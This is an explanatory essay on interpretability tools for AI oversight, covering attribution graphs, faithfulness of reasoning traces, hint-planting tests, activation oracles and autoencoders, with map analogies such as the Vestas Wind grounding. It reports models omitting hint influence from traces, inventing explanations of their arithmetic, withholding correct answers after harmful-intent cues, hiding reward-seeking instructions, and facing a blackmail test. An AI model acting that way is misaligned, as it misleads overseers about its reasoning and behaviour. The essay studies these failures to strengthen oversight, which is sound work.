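Suppose a graph is a single chain from the word "Digital" to a "Digital" feature, then to "say D_", then to "DAG". Each of the last three nodes gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because each of these nodes is 80% explained. The replacement score is only 0.8³ = 0.51, because the unexplained parts accumulate along the chain. With seven such steps, completeness would still be 0.8, but replacement would fall to 0.21.

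Real graphs show a similar gap. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and the graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 on completeness and 0.37 on replacement. Its replacement score was probably much lower because its paths are generally longer. Reporting only completeness would make the two graphs look almost equally good.

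If deleted nodes count as errors, the same scores also measure the cost of pruning. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another acronym, that of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence used as the cut-off | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by 0.12 despite removing far fewer nodes. This suggests stopping before the losses grow steep, but 137 nodes may already be too many for the reader.

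Neither score covers the simplified diagram that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their supernode diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. Leaving these out is a reasonable editorial choice, and they disclose it. Still, a reader who sees a completeness of 0.8 quoted beside a diagram with ten boxes could easily assume that the boxes explain 80% of what happened. The 0.8 describes the larger graph from which someone chose those boxes, and the diagram's own score is unknown.

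### Same output, different mechanism

Both scores also rely on the assumption that the features interact in the model as they do in the graph. The corrected substitute always gives the same output as the model on the prompt it was built for, but it can reach that output by different steps. An overseer who wants to repair the model needs to know the steps the model actually takes. If a developer disabled a feature because of a misleading graph, the behaviour they wanted to stop could continue.

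The cross-layer design illustrates this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, because each of its features can affect all later layers directly. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it doesn't show an interaction found in the longer version, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If the same interaction occurs in the original model, the more readable graph is less faithful.

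Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by intervening on the original model. In the acronym example, they set the activations of the features in one supernode to the opposite of their original values and measured the effect on the other supernodes. Suppressing the features for each word reduced the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced "say DA_", as expected from the graph. These tests are better evidence than any score calculated from the graph alone because they show that the supernodes correspond to something the model uses.

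The intervention test is also less demanding than it sounds. The researchers kept attention frozen, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the next almost certain to appear, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. They also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. Flipping "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, and they had to push it to −5 times its original value to see a clear one. Their explanation is plausible: this supernode contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. But if experimenters can adjust both where they intervene and how strongly, the test will tend to confirm the graph.

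Their broader tests involved fewer of these choices. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

The results were worse in a test that disturbed the original model and the corrected substitute in the same way and compared everything that followed. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activity better, yet in this test the largest matched the direction of the changes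 slightly less well and had worse errors in their size. Improving the match on outputs therefore doesn't guarantee a better match on mechanisms, and may make that match somewhat worse.

Friedman et al. (2023) found that simplified proxies can match a model on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. Ameisen and colleagues say their own method carries the same risk, because even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and could go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They hope to reduce the risk by training on varied text and by making the substitute model match every layer instead of only the final output, but they can't rule it out.

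In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, scrambling the spelling and capital letters to disguise the request. The model refuses, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. An overseer investigating an attack would often be looking at unusual inputs like this one, where the method does worst. The error nodes at least make the failure obvious, but if a substitute reconstructed the activity well by a different mechanism, there would be no such warning.

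### What frozen attention and silent features hide

Leaving out attention does little harm in the acronym example, because the interesting part is the path from each word to its initial. In other cases it removes the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features active on the text around option B, but did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer. They write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

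A later example from Anthropic matters more for oversight. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the same model 129 two-choice questions that it normally answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. In these preliminary experiments, features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer. Steering against this refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. An overseer would want to know that a model was withholding correct answers, but a graph with frozen attention would leave out the interaction responsible.

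The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and that features for familiar people and known facts suppress them. If the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features. A standard graph omits them because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. That works when someone already suspects what is missing. Otherwise, they would have to choose from tens of millions of inactive features.

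### Letting software do the grouping

Grouping features by hand can take a researcher one or two hours per graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Others have since had more success.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they behave on short test prompts, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". A feature that keeps responding to "Dallas" across these prompts goes into a Dallas group. The rules use fixed thresholds, so a researcher can see why a feature was put in a group and move it if necessary. Across five prompts, the graphs' mean completeness fell from 0.90 to 0.83 and their mean replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54 after the method selected which features to keep.

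These two scores measure the loss from leaving features out, and almost nothing about how the features are grouped. Both stay nearly the same if someone sorts the same features into different groups, even groups that make no sense. Testing the labels requires an intervention, and the paper proposes swapping labelled groups and comparing the result with swaps of matched random features. If a group really represents Texas, swapping it for another state's group should change the model's answer in a way that random swaps do not.

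The choice of test prompts matters too. When the method used English prompts to sort features for a French sentence about the opposite of "petit", it found no valid groups. Adding French prompts improved the result. People noticed this failure, but a less obvious mismatch between the prompts and the sentence might have produced tidy groups with the wrong labels.

A simpler approach is to have a language model do the job. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature in a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, and then group the descriptions. GPT-5 mini grouped the 50 most influential features first, assigned the rest in batches, then merged or removed weak groups. Their instructions made the grouping depend on the prompt. For a question about Dallas, the neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas had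 its own. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

Patel and colleagues compared the machine-made groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. Another language model read a group's description and tried to pick out the one feature in a set of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with machine groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the machine's groups are coherent and that their descriptions fit them. The test is closer to one of legibility than of faithfulness, because it doesn't show that the model being explained uses each group as a unit.

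Their test on capital cities comes closer to measuring faithfulness. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first recall Texas and then Austin. On 100 such questions, the software found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the software failed to group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features, so better grouping could not have helped. Suppressing the groups in the original model made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

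Researchers had already studied this task closely and knew which group to look for, so the result is weaker evidence for cases where nobody knows the answer in advance. On arithmetic, the same software produced labels too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found. The software uses only the features' descriptions, not their layers, their tokens or how strongly they affect one another, so it can merge features with similar descriptions even when they belong to different parts of the computation.

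Quick grouping may be more useful for finding leads. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose ten for people to review, and found two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "of the Flathead River", so it had apparently been planning ahead. Omissions in a diagram matter much less when the goal is to find leads, because a researcher will investigate further before relying on it.

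### Attribution graphs in late 2026

Researchers were still drawing and improving these graphs in 2026, but some now question the first step. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a model's neurons are mostly readable and that researchers had misread the evidence for replacing them. Each neuron can have a positive and a negative pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of these poles have one main job. They did not yet understand about 2 to 4% of them. A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

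This conflicts with the 2025 results from Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoder features did much better than raw neurons on automated tests of interpretability. Cammarata attributes earlier pessimism largely to weak tools and older models, but calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. If the hypothesis is correct, researchers could work without a substitute and avoid the risk that it works differently from the model. They would still have to prune and group the neurons, and find a way to explain attention.

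The largest interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from seeking complete accounts of how models work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is also the aim of an attribution graph. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

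Lindsey's reasons concern overseers' needs more than any particular flaw in the graphs. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models behaved badly and explain the causes publicly. An attribution graph can help an investigator with hours to spend on one output, but would be little use to someone supervising thousands a day.

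Some newer tools simplify more drastically. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. On the acronym prompt, such a list might include "digital" and "acronym" but would not show how one led to the other. Other tools translate internal activity into sentences. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

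## What is lost when a model's reasoning is put into words?

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation with an attribution graph and found a different method. On one path, the model estimated the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". On a parallel path, it found the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

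The written explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. A carrying step could be hidden in the parts of the computation that the graph leaves out, and Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But a hidden carrying step seems unlikely here, because the same features were active when the model answered in the conversation where it gave its explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding during training, without anyone describing it.

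Overseers rarely see a model's computation. They may see its reasoning trace, though many products show only a summary of it. They may also ask for an explanation afterwards, as the researchers did with the sum, and the model can write one even if it never wrote a trace. Any of these texts can omit something that mattered or describe something that never happened.

### What a trace leaves out

Unlike a later explanation, a reasoning trace can be part of the computation. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next, so the model can use the trace as scratch paper. Emmons and colleagues argue that the model must use it this way when a problem is hard enough, whereas on an easy problem the trace may only rationalise an answer the model would have reached anyway.

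Even on a hard problem, much of the work happens inside the model between one word and the next, and a written trace leaves out most of it. A trace also puts parallel work into sequence. If Haiku had written out its real method for the sum, it would have had to give the estimate and the last digit one after the other, although it worked on both at once.

Emmons and colleagues measured how much of the necessary reasoning reaches the page. They took hard problems that a model had solved correctly and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Their instructions to the grader included sample traces for finding the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

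| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation from Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A daydream about clouds shaped like the right numbers | 2 | 2 |

Researchers tested the grader by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense lowered the legibility score, while deleting steps lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high.

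The five models tested scored 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. Most lapses were in coverage. Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess, and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its trace.

These are good results, but coverage measures whether a reader could get from the trace to the answer, and the model may have reached the answer another way. Haiku's story about carrying is clear and leads to 95, so as a trace it would probably have earned full marks on both scales. Emmons and colleagues also warn that the scores may be too optimistic for tasks unlike their benchmarks.

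### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for one kind of omission by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then checking whether it appears in the trace. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful trace should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

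In tests of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. One kind only reordered the options and rarely led a model to switch. The five written kinds produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used poorly predicted its rate, and two models with 32 billion parameters each differed by almost 25 percentage points.

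DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate went from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the increase doesn't show that traces became much more faithful in a year.

The standard for judging a trace matters a great deal. In Young's main analysis, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

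| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden label marks this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

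The methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion and then justify the answer as if the opinion had made no difference. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. An overseer who reads such a trace at least learns that the hint was there and can ask about it, so the more lenient figure from the phrase search is also relevant to oversight.

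The true rates could be higher than these, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. A model that was guessing could have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. The rates could also be lower, because all the hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, tests with wrong hints will overstate how complete traces are when the influence is helpful.

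*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful traces also occur on standard benchmarks with unmodified prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have produced both to fit an answer it was inclined to give anyway. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

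### The summary that users see

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it said that users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the unaltered trace. Only the first concerns legibility. A safety team inside the company can read the trace, but a customer approving an agent's work sees only the summary. Researchers outside the company cannot read the trace either. Emmons and colleagues scored internal traces, so they could include only models whose traces they could access.

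A summary mainly treats a reasoning trace as a mapmaker treats a winding line, simplifying it to its main turning points and smoothing away false starts. For example, an agent might plan to keep records with missing values, find that the analysis fails, consider estimating the values, and then drop the records because that is quicker. A summary might read "removed incomplete records to prepare the data". This is accurate, and may be enough for someone who only wants to know what happened. But a reviewer with ten minutes would have learned from the abandoned options that the agent had a choice and made it for convenience.

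Two experiments suggest what a shorter or tidier text can lose, although neither tested summaries of traces. In the first, Young searched for hint-related keywords separately in the traces and in the final answers shown to users. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Brevity could also explain much of the gap, because the prompt asked the model only to select an answer, not to explain its choice. In either case, someone who saw only the answer would usually have had no sign of the hint, even when it was plain in the trace.

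In the other experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into text and then try to rebuild the activations from that text. They changed the text and measured how much worse the rebuilding became. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French did little harm. Cutting it to two or three sentences lost a substantial amount of information, and so did making it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. This suggests that some of the contradictions carried information. A summariser that resolves every contradiction in a reasoning trace may similarly hide that the model was undecided.

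A company that holds both the reasoning traces and their summaries could fairly easily test the summaries directly. It could plant hints, keep the cases where the trace mentions them, and count how often the summary does too.

### Explanations written afterwards

An explanation given afterward can fail in more ways than a reasoning trace, because the model has to reconstruct or invent what it did. But Mayne and colleagues found in their test that such explanations often helped an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case.

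The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs concerned medical or business predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The conclusions were the same when reasoning traces replaced the explanations.

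Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Dilemmas of this kind had the lowest average score, 0.06, compared with 0.43 for predicting diabetes. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, which accounts for some of the shortfall, but less than half of it in the two models the researchers checked.

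They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the advantage was small. GPT-5 models scored 0.36 with their own explanations and 0.32 with the unrelated model's, and the gap was narrower in the other families. So explanations from a model with no access to the computation it was explaining still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible argument for an answer helps an observer predict similar answers, whichever model writes it.

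This helps to reconcile the prediction test with the hint tests. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease mainly from age and chest pain, and cites both in its explanations. An observer who reads them will predict its other diagnoses well. Then someone adds a note that a famous cardiologist expects this patient to be healthy, and the model changes its answer but still cites age and chest pain. The explanation conveys the model's usual criteria but omits the unusual cause, so it does well on the prediction test and fails the hint test. Such explanations can be very useful to an overseer checking routine decisions, but they are least reliable when something unexpected has influenced the model, which is often when an investigator needs them.

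Neither test would have caught Haiku's false claim that it carried. Nobody had planted a hint, and carrying gives the same answers as the method the model used. An observer could predict that the model would answer 96 to 37 + 59 with or without the explanation, so the prediction test would not have revealed the problem. Finding the false step required a tool for inspecting the model's internal computation.

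Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A developer could then report that a model rarely fails the test, yet have learned little about the model's explanations.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers can use attribution graphs to check a model's account of itself, but the graphs take time to read. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words. These descriptions can be as easy to read as a self-explanation, and they don't depend on the original model being honest about itself.

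Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. The oracle receives a question, such as "Is the user a woman?", together with some placeholder symbols. Where a placeholder's own activation is h and the activation under study is v, the software replaces h with

h + |h| × v / |v|

This adds v after scaling it to the same length as h. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples whose correct responses they already knew. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activation.

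Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On another task, where a model followed hidden instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of that kind 52%. The text given to the models did not contain the secrets in readable form, so the oracle must have drawn something from the activations. But it got the secret word wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it will often answer even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

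Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix problems that users had reported, including oracles inventing details and giving answers too vague to be wrong. Oracles could also succeed through text inversion, which means reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. An overseer might then think that the oracle had revealed the model's private reasoning when it had only recovered text from the prompt.

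To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues built training questions from reasoning traces. They gave the oracle activations from the first part of a trace and asked it about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. The new oracle was less vague but initially produced more inventions, which the researchers attributed to its making more specific claims. Later changes, including simply inserting the activation more strongly, reduced the inventions.

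They also found a simple way to screen out most wrong answers. On a version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, the accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, an overseer would go from 47 right answers and 53 wrong ones to about 18 right, one wrong and 81 with no answer. That is a good trade for an overseer who would act on a wrong answer. The check may work less well outside such tests, because ten samples from one oracle can share a mistake and vague answers agree easily.

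The natural language autoencoders from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no questions. The researchers score the rebuilt activation as

1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the text gives 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This is a rare case where software can check how much information a text preserves, but the score applies to the whole description and can't show that any one sentence is accurate.

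The score also doesn't reward readability. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score continued to rise. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a document, and started the training with the resulting summaries. They acknowledge that this brings unknown biases into the descriptions, which kept the style of those summaries. An overseer therefore reads internal activity in a format that began as another model's guess about it. As training continued, the descriptions became more informative but less well written, so the two aims conflicted here too.

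A substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more often right than claims that appeared once. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the damage isn't a reliable test of whether a given claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

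All of these errors concern the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

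The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. A user had asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model had been told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave even numbers and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

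If these descriptions don't mention a thought, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't have it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions reflected this suspicion less often than its own writing did. The researchers had sampled only 50 words from each long response, but even the descriptions of words right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

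### Omission and fabrication

A text about a model's reasoning can fail by omitting part of what happened, as when a trace leaves out the professor, or by fabricating something that didn't happen, as with the Korean chronicle and, as far as anyone can tell, Haiku's carrying.

Mapmakers have many operators for omitting features and several for distorting them, but none for inventing them. A displaced house is drawn in the wrong place, but it stands for a real house. Even typify, which replaces twenty houses with seven evenly spaced squares, requires a street with houses on it. Haiku's explanation is hard to defend as a typical way to add two numbers, because the question was how the model had reached this particular sum, and the explanation described how humans do arithmetic.

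Omission and fabrication can be hard to tell apart without a record of the reasoning. Suppose a trace never mentions the professor and argues for answer C from the chemistry. If both the chemistry and the professor influenced the model, the trace omits one of two causes. If the model chose C because of the professor and then composed a chemistry argument to match, the trace gives a fabricated reason. A hint test gives the same result in both cases.

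Omission and invention call for conflicting remedies. An overseer who suspects an omission can ask for more detail or go back to a fuller record. If the writer tends to invent, asking for more detail may only produce more inventions. Both the oracles and the autoencoders were more likely to be wrong when they were specific. An overseer might therefore use a short, general description to decide where to look, and check each name, number or step in a longer one against the input, the log or the model's behaviour.

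## How do simplified maps mislead their readers?

A map can dangerously mislead a competent reader by leaving something out, even if everything it shows is real. On 29 November 2014, the racing yacht Vestas Wind hit a reef in the Indian Ocean at about 16 knots, although its navigator had looked at the area several times on an electronic chart. The reef was in the chart's database but did not appear at the zoom levels the navigator had used.

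### A reef that vanished on zooming out

The reef is part of the Cargados Carajos Shoals, which lie about 240 nautical miles north-east of Mauritius and stretch about 36 nautical miles from north to south. They have appeared on charts since the 17th century. Oxenbould, Honey and Hawley (2015), in *Independent Report into the Stranding of Vestas Wind*, found nothing wrong with the survey, which India's hydrographic office carried out between 2008 and 2010. The yacht's electronic charts came from a private company, C-Map, and showed different amounts of detail at different zoom levels.

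| View | What it showed at the shoals |
|---|---|
| C-Map's basic world map | No reef or islands |
| Detailed C-Map charts, levels A and B (about 1:3.3 million and 1:1.1 million) | No reef or islands, but optional outlines marked areas with more detailed data |
| Level C (about 1:330,000) | No reef, except a fragment at the southern tip |
| Level D, the most detailed | Reef and islands |
| Official paper chart at 1:3.5 million | Reef and islands |

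On the basic world map and at level B, the shoals appeared as a blue patch with printed depths of 20, 46, 51, 57 and 82 metres. The 46 was the most prominent, and the skipper and navigator concluded that the water was at least 40 metres deep. They had overlooked the 20, but noticing it would not have saved them, because their yacht needed only about 5 metres of water. The convention of always printing the shallowest depth is meant to prevent this kind of accident, but a sailor who relied on it here would have assumed at least 20 metres of water and still hit the reef.

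Official electronic charts follow a stricter rule, which requires reefs and islands to stay visible at every zoom level, but the popular racing software could not use those charts. Hydro International's *Charting Aspects of the Volvo Ocean Race Stranding* reports that another company, Navionics, corrected its own chart.

Oxenbould and colleagues blamed both the chart and the way the crew used it. The race organisers had changed the permitted racing area the evening before the start, which brought the shoals into the course. The navigator first checked the change on a personal laptop that had only the basic world map. One of the yacht's two navigation laptops also had only that map, and the investigators could not establish which of the two he later used to check the depth. He did not consult the paper charts on board.

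Most of the other navigators in the race noticed the danger on their electronic charts because the blue patch or the outlines prompted them to zoom in. They were generally surprised to find reefs and islands. Vestas Wind's navigator had the outlines switched on too, but missed their significance. Even a user who zoomed in could have missed the reef. In Expedition, one of the yacht's navigation programs, a user who zoomed in fully just outside an outlined area and then moved across into it would not see the detailed chart.

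The mistake about the depth also weakened the crew's other safeguards. Since nobody expected danger, the navigator went to sleep, and nobody was using the radar or watching a screen that may have been showing the reef. About 23 seconds before the impact, the crew on deck noticed disturbed water. They were expecting to cross an underwater mountain, so they assumed it was causing the disturbance. Similarly, an overseer who has read that an agent "cleaned the data" may take a sharp fall in the number of records as a sign that the cleaning worked.

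### Judging distance from the Tube map

London's Tube map distorts both distances and directions. The line between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate, for example, runs east to west on the map but north to south in reality. These distortions don't harm passengers who only want to know where to change trains, but they can mislead those who use the map to judge which of two routes is shorter.

Guo (2010), in *Mind the Map!*, studied whether a route's length on the London Underground map affects passengers' choice of route. The study used 18,894 trips from a 1998 to 2005 survey, all between pairs of stations with more than one plausible route. Guo measured each route's length on the map, took its travel time from a planning model, and estimated how map length and travel time each affected passengers' choices.

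Other things being equal, passengers were about 0.42% less likely to choose a route if it looked 10% longer on the map, and about 0.19% less likely if it took 10% longer to ride. Guo concluded that passengers trust the map about twice as much as their own experience. The ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.7 among people who used the Underground at least five days a week, so familiarity seemed to weaken the map's influence without removing it.

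Both effects are small. If 40% of passengers would otherwise take a route, making it look 10% longer would reduce that to about 39.8%. The comparison with experience is also shaky, because the travel times came from a model of the morning peak instead of passengers' own journeys. Errors in those times would make travel time look less influential than it was. The survey recorded which routes people took but not whether they had looked at the map. *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?* questions how well such results hold in practice, because its discussion of earlier studies suggests that what people already know about a city may interact with what they see on the map.

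The symbols for changing trains may matter too. Oxford Circus is crowded, but its single dot makes the change look easy. Guo estimated that the dot attracts 516 extra passengers each weekday, less than half a percent of the more than 110,000 who change there. At Baker Street, where the map has two linked symbols, the estimate was 216 fewer passengers.

Written explanations also contain accidental signals of this kind. An agent's account might spend a paragraph on one step because it was hard to describe and half a line on another because it was simple. A reader could easily assume that the step with the longer description was more important, although the other step might have changed the result.

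### Class breaks and boundaries

A map of statistics usually puts the values into classes and gives each class a colour. The choice of classes can create a pattern or remove one. Suppose that six districts have workforces of equal size and these unemployment rates:

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A: 4.8% | B: 5.1% | C: 5.2% |
| South | F: 9.7% | E: 5.6% | D: 5.4% |

If the mapmaker uses a dark colour for every district with unemployment above 5%, five of the six are dark, and unemployment looks like a problem for the whole region. If the cutoff is 7.5%, only F is dark, and the problem looks local. Both maps are accurate, but the first gives B the same colour as F, which is 4.6 percentage points higher, and a different colour from A, which is only 0.3 points lower. The second map gives a better general picture because the districts in each class are more alike. But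 if the government gives aid to every district above 5%, an official distributing it needs the first map.

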